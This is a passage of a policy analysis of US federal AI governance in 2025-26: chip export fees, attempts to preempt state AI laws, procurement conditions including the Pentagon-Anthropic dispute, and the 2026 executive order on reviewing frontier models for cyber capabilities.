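Reading the policy as state intervention explains why the government would charge for chip sales to China. There is no security reason to charge, because a payment does not make a dangerous chip safer and a chip that is safe to sell does not need one. Congressional Research Service analysts reported that former officials objected to trading security decisions for revenue, partly because the United States had long refused to bargain with China over such controls. Supporters answered that the 15 per cent would recover taxpayer losses from earlier chip bans,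 according to the law firm Steptoe. Recovering losses explains why the government would want the money, but not why the payment should depend on a meeting between Huang and the president.

A company that needs the president's permission also has reason to stay close to him, and he has reason to care who runs it, even if the government holds no shares or board seat. Mollman and Feldman report that Trump phoned Huang twice between Huang's resignation and return, and that the vice president offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about bringing Huang back.

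However, the H200 terms are less restrictive than the near-ban they replaced, which people who call the deals intervention tend to leave out. They also tend to overlook that the H20 deal rested on an announcement, while the H200 deal rests on a public rule and tariff from January 2026 that apply to AMD as well as Nvidia. Officials still have a good deal of discretion because they choose the buyers and can grant exemptions, but competitors can at least read the terms. The US government also had less control over the trade than its fee and licences suggest, since smugglers avoided both and the Chinese government kept out many of the chips that American officials had approved.

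## Is overriding state AI laws deregulation or a transfer of power to Washington?

States have written most of the American laws that deal specifically with AI. They enacted 145 in 2025, over 50 per cent more than the year before, according to the tracking firm MultiState, cited by S&P Global. Trump and Republican leaders in Congress have tried to block these laws with a federal statute, lawsuits and threats to withhold money. Congress has twice refused to pass the statute, and federal agencies are well behind schedule on the other measures. Colorado weakened its AI law in May 2026 while federal lawyers were challenging it in court, but the state had begun the rewrite for its own reasons.

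### Why an executive order is not enough

Preemption rests on the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Even where Congress has not expressly displaced state rules, courts can set aside a state law if nobody could obey both it and a federal law, if it obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, or if Congress has regulated the subject so thoroughly that it left no room for the states. A valid agency rule can also preempt state law, because the agency is using power Congress gave it.

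An executive order cannot override state AI laws without a statute behind it. As Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Trump's order of December 2025 does not claim to override any. It directs officials to look for existing federal law that might, and to make it harder for states to pass or enforce AI laws in the meantime. Because the administration has removed federal AI rules and declined to write new ones, it has few rules that could override a state's.

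### The moratorium and the defence bill

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed its budget bill with a clause barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The clause set no federal rules in their place. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but Senate procedure excludes clauses that have no real budgetary purpose. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate commerce committee, therefore made the ban a condition of receiving federal broadband money. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, forty state attorneys general opposed the ban, as did hundreds of state legislators from both parties. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported it.

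On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the clause. That margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz had agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who wanted stronger protection for children and musicians. When Blackburn abandoned the compromise, the clause was certain to fail, and Cruz joined nearly every other senator in voting to remove it.

House Republican leaders tried again that November with the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump called for a single federal standard, but members of both parties objected, and the leaders gave up in early December. Trump signed Order 14365 on 11 December.

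### The lawsuits

The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department set it up in January 2026. The order suggests two main legal grounds for the challenges.

One is interstate commerce. The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade among the states, and courts have inferred that states may not unduly interfere with that trade even when Congress has passed no law. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argued in September 2025 that some state AI laws do this. Bullock thinks the argument would probably fail. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. Bullock reads the decision to mean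 that a state law generally survives unless it deliberately favours local businesses, and the main AI laws do not.

An older test, from a 1970 case about Arizona cantaloupes, lets a court strike down a law whose burden on trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. To use it against New York's AI safety law, a judge would have to decide that the law does little for New Yorkers' safety, which Bullock considers a question for legislators. The claim is therefore weak, but it could still succeed because six of the nine justices in the pork case preserved the older test.

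The other ground is that existing federal regulations preempt the state laws, but there are few such regulations. Bullock also noted that any company with a good claim of this kind could already sue without the government's help.

In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went to court to challenge a 2024 Colorado law that required companies to guard against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law, according to LawFuel. The department argued mainly that the law denied people equal protection, partly because of provisions meant to promote diversity. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes its claim that developers would have to "discriminate based on race, sex, religion, and other protected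 characteristics". Harmeet Dhillon, an assistant attorney general, also made a political objection, accusing Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", as Axios reported in *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement. LexBlog explains that Colorado's attorney general had agreed to the pause because legislators were already rewriting the law. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* adds that xAI agreed not to seek an injunction until the state had finished its detailed rules. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* describes the suspension as a court blocking the law, which makes it sound like a federal victory, but the judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional. The new version drops many of the disputed provisions, so a court may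 never decide that question.

In July xAI sued Minnesota over its ban on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into realistic nude images. The state can seek $500,000 for each violation. The Justice Department again filed in support of the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed to sue (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). He found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). He did not rule on xAI's free speech argument. xAI appealed on 4 September, the day of the ruling.

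The Minnesota case bears out Bullock's warning about the exception for child safety laws in Order 14365. Supporters of the order had pointed to this exception, but it covers only the proposal that officials were to send to Congress, so the task force can still challenge a law that protects children along with adults.

### The list and the broadband money

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. A leaked draft had attacked California's law on frontier models by name. The final version names only Colorado's law, though Bullock still thought California's and New York's were probable targets. The list would have no legal force of its own, but two of the order's other tools depend on it.

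The first is money. Congress created a $42.45 billion broadband programme in 2021, and states had expected to spend part of it, estimated at more than $21 billion, on things other than building networks. Under the order, a state with a listed law would lose its share of this non-construction money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

The power to attach conditions to federal grants belongs to Congress. The Supreme Court has required that conditions be clear when a state accepts the money, relate to the purpose of the grant and stop short of coercion. Congress did not mention AI laws when it set up the broadband programme, and federal officials divided the money among the states in 2023. The order requires the department to explain how a patchwork of AI rules threatens broadband, presumably to supply the missing connection between AI laws and the purpose of the grant.

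Other agencies must consider whether they could make grants conditional on a state signing a binding agreement not to enforce its AI laws. A state official could then suspend by contract a law that the state legislature had passed, without a vote in Congress.

Bullock expected that the threat to funding would influence states more than any other part of the order, whether or not it would survive in court. He cites the conservative commentators Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who observed that small rural states need the broadband money while California and New York can afford to lose it. The threat therefore puts more pressure on Trump's political allies than on the states that regulate AI most.

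So far it is only a threat. The list and the broadband conditions were both due on 11 March 2026. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that neither had appeared, and neither is known to have appeared since.

### The two commissions

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters and telephone companies, also has to wait for the list. It then has 90 days to start considering a national reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Its authority would have to come from the Communications Act, which covers communication by wire and radio, and AI models are not obviously either. The FCC lost a similar argument in 2019, when a federal appeals court held that it could not ban all state net neutrality rules after disclaiming its own power to impose such rules on broadband companies. If the FCC succeeded, AI developers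 would again have a federal duty to report on their models, like the one Trump ended on his first day.

The FTC has gone further with its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It published the draft on 1 July 2026, nearly four months late, and took comments until the end of the month. The FTC argues that customers expect an AI system to answer as accurately as it can, so a company that secretly steers the answers toward other goals may be deceiving them in violation of the FTC Act, even if it does so to comply with a state law. The draft gives Colorado's law as an example, although Colorado had by then removed the duty to prevent discrimination.

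The draft also concedes that a company may avoid deception by being truthful about what its model aims to do. That undermines the case for preemption, because a company could obey a state law and tell its customers that it does. The International Center for Law & Economics, which usually argues for less regulation, told the FTC it knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with both state and federal law. EPIC (2026) argued that the FTC has no authority to preempt these laws. A policy statement also would not bind a court.

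The draft may matter more for developers than for states. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains that the FTC would pursue companies whose systems serve undisclosed goals, including ideological ones. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* calls this a "fairly aggressive theory of regulating AI models" and notes that it comes from an administration trying to reduce AI regulation. About six months earlier, the same commission cancelled the Rytr settlement and took a narrow view of when an AI company is liable for deception. The two positions are compatible because Rytr concerned lies that customers might tell, while the draft concerns what the company itself leads people to expect. But the draft would give officials considerable influence over a model's answers.

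### What the states did

States kept legislating, and nearly every state whose legislature met in 2026 considered bills to regulate AI, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026). California enacted several laws on chatbots and digital replicas of people, and Illinois passed a bill requiring independent audits of some large frontier developers. New York's governor signed a frontier safety law within days of Trump's order, after negotiating its maximum fine for a first violation down from $10 million to $1 million.

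Many of the new bills are narrower than earlier ones. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported that lawmakers had retreated from broad bills holding developers responsible for bias after governors vetoed or derailed such bills as too hard on the industry. Lawmakers turned instead to subjects such as chatbots' interactions with children and employers' use of AI. Federal pressure may explain some of this. Axios reported that the White House was intervening in Republican states to change AI bills it disliked, a form of pressure that counts of lawsuits and rules would miss. But governors had blocked broad bills well before the order.

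Colorado retreated the furthest. Its 2024 law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to June and then replaced it, with the House passing the new version 57–6. The replacement starts in January 2027 and covers only automated systems used for "consequential decisions" about people. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026)) and relies mostly on telling people when such a system is involved. The federal lawsuit probably sped up the rewrite but did not start it. Governor Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original law in 2024, and the first delay came four months before Trump's order.

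### Are fifty sets of rules too many?

The practical case for preemption is that a developer offers the same model in every state, so it must either satisfy the strictest legislature or track the differences between states. Jones, writing for a trade association of technology companies, complains of definitions, duties and enforcement that vary from state to state, and of bills that would make developers liable for what their users do. Large companies can afford lawyers to manage this more easily than start-ups can. A big state may also end up making rules for people who cannot vote there. Two Republican members of Congress, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, made this complaint about New York in a letter, calling it a "de facto national regulator". Trump also argues, according to Fortune (2026), that a cluttered set of rules is too risky in a race with China.

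States and their supporters reply that Congress can end the patchwork whenever it agrees on national rules. Until then, preemption would replace fifty sets of rules with none, which critics in both parties call a gift to the largest AI companies. States have always had the main responsibility for public safety, and national companies already comply with different state laws on many subjects. All fifty states, for example, have their own rules on when a company must tell people about a data breach.

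The state laws also conflict less than their number suggests. A ban on fake sexual images, for example, does not require a developer to train its model differently for each state. New York revised its frontier AI law to follow California's more closely, although Illinois has since added audits that California does not require.

The supporters' case for overriding state laws is strongest for rules on how companies build and test models, since one model serves the whole country. It is much weaker for rules on how a Denver employer uses software to choose among Denver applicants. The Colorado law that Trump's order singled out mostly regulated local uses like this.

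### What would replace the state laws?

In March 2026, the White House sent Congress four pages of recommendations for a national framework, which Axios described as closer to a list of priorities than a concrete plan. An ordinary bill effectively needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Republicans could not reach that number alone. Later drafts paired preemption of state laws with federal duties that might attract Democrats.

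The June draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft in September went further in both restricting states and regulating companies. It would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

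The moratorium of 2025 was deregulation because it would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws and put nothing in their place. The Senate draft is a transfer of power to Washington because it would override state laws but leave the biggest developers with more regulation than they have now, including a federal veto that Biden's order did not contain.

Nelson counts the attempts to stop states from regulating AI as federal consolidation. Her description fits Order 14365 better than the moratorium, which would have taken power from the states without Washington using it. Under the order, Commerce Department officials would choose which state laws count as onerous, and the FTC would judge when a model's answers are deceptive. Neither agency would need a new law from Congress, and two states with similar laws could receive different treatment.

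Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026, and unfinished bills will lapse in January, when a new Congress meets with Democrats in control of both chambers. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will outlast the midterm elections, but that the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Democrats are unlikely to pass preemption without federal duties, and Trump, who rejected new AI rules throughout September, could veto a bill that includes them.

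## How does the government shape AI by buying it?

Federal agencies can set terms for the AI they buy without a national AI law. Since 2025 officials have asked suppliers for politically neutral models, American products and, at the Pentagon, permission to use a model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon that permission in February 2026. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told military contractors to stop all business with the company. One federal court has since ruled that these actions were unconstitutional retaliation, while another has upheld the Pentagon's decision to keep Anthropic out of its own supply chain.

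### How a purchase becomes a rule

An agency writes its conditions into the invitation to bid. A developer that wants the sale can change its model for all customers or build a separate version for the government. If a separate version would cost more than the sale is worth, the developer will probably change the model for everyone, and its other customers will also get a product built to the government's conditions. Large contractors also pass conditions on to their suppliers, so a condition can bind a company that never negotiated with an agency.

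How far a condition spreads to other customers depends on what it covers. A developer can easily vary its usage terms for each customer. Anthropic offers national security agencies a version called Claude Gov, with fewer restrictions than its commercial product. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A condition on the opinions a model tends to express is harder to confine to one customer, because doing so may require training a second model.

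A company can refuse the government's conditions and give up the federal business. Officials also need legal authority to impose them. A 1949 law lets the president set purchasing policy to promote economy and efficiency, but several federal courts blocked Biden from using it to require Covid-19 vaccination for contractors' employees.

The First Amendment also limits how the government can use its buying power. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that officials generally cannot end a contract to punish the contractor for speaking on public matters, though judges must weigh that right against the government's interests as a buyer. In 2013 it struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal AIDS money adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition extended beyond the work the government was funding. The government is therefore much freer to specify what a product must do than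 to control what its maker says or sells elsewhere.

### What the budget office asks of agencies

The two memos that the White House budget office issued in April 2025 kept more of Biden's approach than the administration's speeches suggest. M-25-21, which covers the use of AI, directed agencies to adopt it faster but also gave them a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before they use it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and offer people a way to appeal. If a system falls short, the agency must stop using it unless a senior official grants a waiver. National security systems are exempt. The Colorado law that the administration challenged in court required some of the same precautions from private companies.

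M-25-22, on buying AI, applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from about October 2025. Suppliers may not use non-public government data to train their commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies must also seek terms that make it easy to move their data to another supplier, and they must favour American AI where they can. Any careful customer would ask for most of these terms, so they are weak evidence that the government is steering the industry. The preference for American AI is industrial policy, but its effect is mild because American companies already lead the market.

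### Order 14319 and "woke AI"

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its images, an apparent reference to Google's Gemini. It allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Its developer also must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

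The order acknowledges that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", and relies instead on the government's rights as a customer. New contracts must require suppliers to follow the principles. If a supplier breaks the terms and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model.

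The budget office's guidance, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It requires agencies to get four things from a supplier: its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and limits, instructions for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, such as the standing instructions the developer gives the model or the results of bias tests. They must also add the terms to existing contracts where practicable.

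In practice, a supplier can comply largely by providing documents, most of which large developers already publish. Neutrality would be much harder to enforce, because people disagree about what a neutral answer on abortion or policing would be, and the order names only one ideology as an example of bias. An official who wanted to punish a company could probably find an answer to object to.

It is hard to tell whether the order has changed any models. OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in their models in autumn 2025, a few months after Trump signed it. But both companies had worked on the problem before the order, and they have customers with a range of political views to please.

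### The almost free deals

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the whole government. Under its OneGov programme, it negotiates one price for all agencies instead of having each negotiate its own. In August 2025 OpenAI offered its business version of ChatGPT to each agency for $1 for a year, and Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for the same price. Google then charged 47 cents and xAI 42 cents.

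These prices cannot cover the cost of running the models. The companies presumably hoped that federal employees would come to depend on their products and that agencies would later pay full price. M-25-22 tells agencies to guard against this risk. GSA has since extended the programme to smaller suppliers. Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, describes discounts from a Maryland firm that run until September 2028.

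A company may change its model to keep its place among federal suppliers, even if its contract earns it only $1. Central purchasing lets officials remove a supplier quickly. On the day Trump told agencies to drop Anthropic, GSA announced that its shared AI platform would immediately suspend all of the company's models.

### The contract clause of 2026

In early March 2026, the General Services Administration proposed a standard AI clause for the government-wide contracts it manages. The draft required suppliers to grant an irrevocable licence to use their AI for "any lawful Government purpose", and the system could not refuse a task because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. It also required AI systems to be American, barred suppliers from training on government data and incorporated the "Unbiased AI Principles". Companies selling AI to civilian agencies would have faced much of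 what the Pentagon was demanding from Anthropic.

Contractors objected, and GSA published a revised draft in June. Comments were due by 3 August (Edwards (2026), in *GSA Seeks Comments on Draft AI Data Safeguarding Clause*). Suppliers thought the new version was better but not good enough, according to Robles (2026), in *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections, including to the neutrality principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

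GSA issued the clause around 1 October as a "deviation", which lets an agency depart from ordinary purchasing regulations before making a formal rule. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that formal rulemaking would follow. The final wording included some changes that industry groups had requested and took effect on 19 October, according to Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. Some people who had commented on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*).

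GSA published two drafts of this clause and companies won changes, so Nelson's complaint that the newer tools of AI policy involve no notice or comment fits it poorly. The clause also applies the same terms to competing suppliers. Still, it took effect as a rule for AI companies without an act of Congress or a finished rulemaking.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them. While both limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top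 Secret clearance after eighteen months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

That autumn, officials who were considering Claude for a new internal platform asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

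Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats contradict each other, since the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

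In a social media post more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this meant that a shipbuilder with a military contract could not use Claude for its payroll.

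OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also reflected prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and principles about human responsibility for the use of force. But OpenAI had accepted use for "all lawful purposes", and its limits largely followed existing law and Pentagon policy, whereas Anthropic wanted limits stricter than the law. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

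The formal designation, issued on 3 March, was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the only analysis behind it, a four-page memo, one working day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

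More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026, at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. The threat to Anthropic therefore came mostly from the business it might lose with other customers.

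### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, which challenged the measures in two courts on 9 March. Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Companies must challenge measures taken under the 2018 law directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

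In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute let Hegseth forbid contractors' private dealings with Anthropic. In Lin's view, Section 3252 deals with covert sabotage, so a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms is not an adversary.

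The Pentagon's explanation also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might switch off Claude during a military operation. A week later, after Anthropic explained that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, he discussed only the risk that a future version might contain hidden flaws. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and relied instead on its distrust of the company.

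The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion, after weighing the financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing military technology during a conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon reaffirmed the exclusion in June, according to Miller (2026) in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. The court upheld the exclusion on 25 September by a 2–1 vote.

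Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), held that the 2018 law does not require bad intent. He reasoned that to "manipulate" a product can mean to control how it works, and that Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some tasks. He concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. He also found the process fair because the company learned of the decision promptly and could contest it afterwards.

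Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the same words as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). She warned that under the majority's definition, any supplier willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable is a risk. CCIA, a trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, fears that ordinary software licences could now count against a contractor.

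The two courts also saw the same events differently. Katsas cited the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control as proof that Anthropic's restrictions could stop government work, while Lin saw a problem that the company had promptly resolved. Katsas described a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation that left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform. Lin found only that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the operation, and that Amodei had then told the Pentagon he had no objection.

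Both rulings could survive because they involve different laws. The Pentagon could then keep Claude out of its own contracts and subcontracts, while other agencies and contractors' commercial businesses could still use it. The government had already told the courts that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But the difference between the laws does not settle the judges' other disagreement, over whether the Pentagon was punishing speech.

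Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse thinks the court will probably grant it, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). Vincent reports that the Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026)).

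### May a supplier limit what an army does?

The Pentagon has a good argument about who should decide. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can outlaw a weapon or a form of surveillance, but nobody elected Amodei. Soldiers also need to know that a tool will work. Michael said Anthropic had offered, at a meeting in December 2025, to consider exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called in real time, but a commander under attack may not have time to call.

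But Anthropic's limits were narrower than the word "veto" implies. The company had no way to interrupt an operation, and it claimed no say over the many military uses its contract allowed. A manufacturer often knows better than its customer what its product can do safely. Existing law also doesn't fully address surveillance if, as Amodei argued, legislators wrote it before anyone could use AI to analyse data about millions of people.

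Even if the Pentagon is right, its argument only justifies switching to another supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon can choose any AI supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. Excluding Anthropic from subcontracts goes further but at least concerns the Pentagon's own systems. Telling the housing finance agency to drop Claude, or telling contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic, did not make any weapon more reliable. Lin called these measures an exercise of "sovereign power, not contractual power", because they aimed to make an example of one company and deter others.

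The government also acted as though it trusted Anthropic more than it admitted. In April 2026, while its lawyers were defending the designation, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun deploying it. Two months later, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models.

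### Has the government stepped back?

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its model on his terms. A government that had stepped back from AI would have left Anthropic's two limits to the company and its customers, and could have bought elsewhere if it disliked them. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, but doing so would have been a far greater intrusion than the reporting duty that Biden based on the same law.

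The "any lawful use" term removes a restriction that Anthropic had placed on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it gives officials more control over the company. People who fear government surveillance lose a safeguard. The term does not make AI safer, give the public new rights, or give Anthropic more freedom.

The dispute is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole. Anthropic kept its limits, and the government pointed to the company's growing revenue in spring 2026, although Lin's injunction was protecting the company by then. Most federal purchasing of AI since 2025 has consisted of documents, discounts and data protection terms. But suppliers now know that officials may respond to a refusal by targeting a company's other customers. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the Pentagon can treat openly stated limits on a product as a security risk, whatever the supplier's motives.

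## What changed when the government began reviewing frontier models in 2026?

On 2 June 2026 Trump invited AI companies to show the government their most powerful models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models, although the company had given officials a preview, and Anthropic switched the models off worldwide. By October officials had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google under a framework the White House kept secret. The Pentagon had at least started from its rights as a customer in its dispute with Anthropic, whereas the Commerce Department's order determined whom Anthropic could serve even though the department was not buying anything.

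### Why officials became worried about hacking

Large computer programs contain mistakes, some of which let an outsider read private data or take over the machine. Security researchers call such a flaw a "zero-day" if the software's maker doesn't yet know about it, because the maker has had no days to fix it. Finding a zero-day in well-tested software and writing code that exploits it both take skill and patience.

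In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws. Mondaq says Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could find and exploit serious flaws by themselves and in large numbers, and treats them as the reason the administration changed course. Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws in their own systems and repair them. But a repair protects only the people who install it, and a small hospital may take months to do so. It therefore matters a good deal who gets such a model first and how long they have it before everyone else does.

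The Commerce Department already had access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release, under agreements its AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, signed with the companies in August 2024. Trump's officials renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the Action Plan recommended that the center test frontier models for security risks. The agreements were voluntary and gave officials no say over when a company released a model.

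The Week's *AI* reports two other explanations for the change of policy. Other countries had begun to write their own AI rules, and David Sacks had lost his post as Trump's AI adviser in March, leaving technology companies with one fewer ally in the White House. According to a Politico report summarised by Raw Story, the president's staff had split into rival camps by May. Sacks still spoke for those who wanted to leave companies alone so that they could beat China, while Hegseth, the defence secretary, led a group that wanted greater barriers around models like Mythos.

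Trump planned to sign an AI executive order on 21 May but called it off hours beforehand. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) says that Sacks had reportedly attended briefings on the draft and indicated that he would not oppose voluntary testing. He then told Trump that the testing would work as a licensing system in practice and slow releases. He also feared that a future administration could easily make it compulsory. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm, describes the order Trump signed twelve days later as a scaled-back version. The maximum review period had fallen from 90 days to 30, and the Commerce Department had gained a role.

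### What the order of 2 June provides

Trump's Executive Order 14409 covers only dangers from a model's cyber capabilities. A model becomes a "covered frontier model" if its "advanced cyber capabilities" pass a threshold that officials set through classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models meet it. A developer may therefore have to ask whether its model is covered. Biden's reporting requirement covered other dangers too, and its published computing threshold let developers work out for themselves whether they had to report.

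The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company that takes part can ask officials whether an unfinished model counts as covered. If it does, the company can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. The company can then help officials choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

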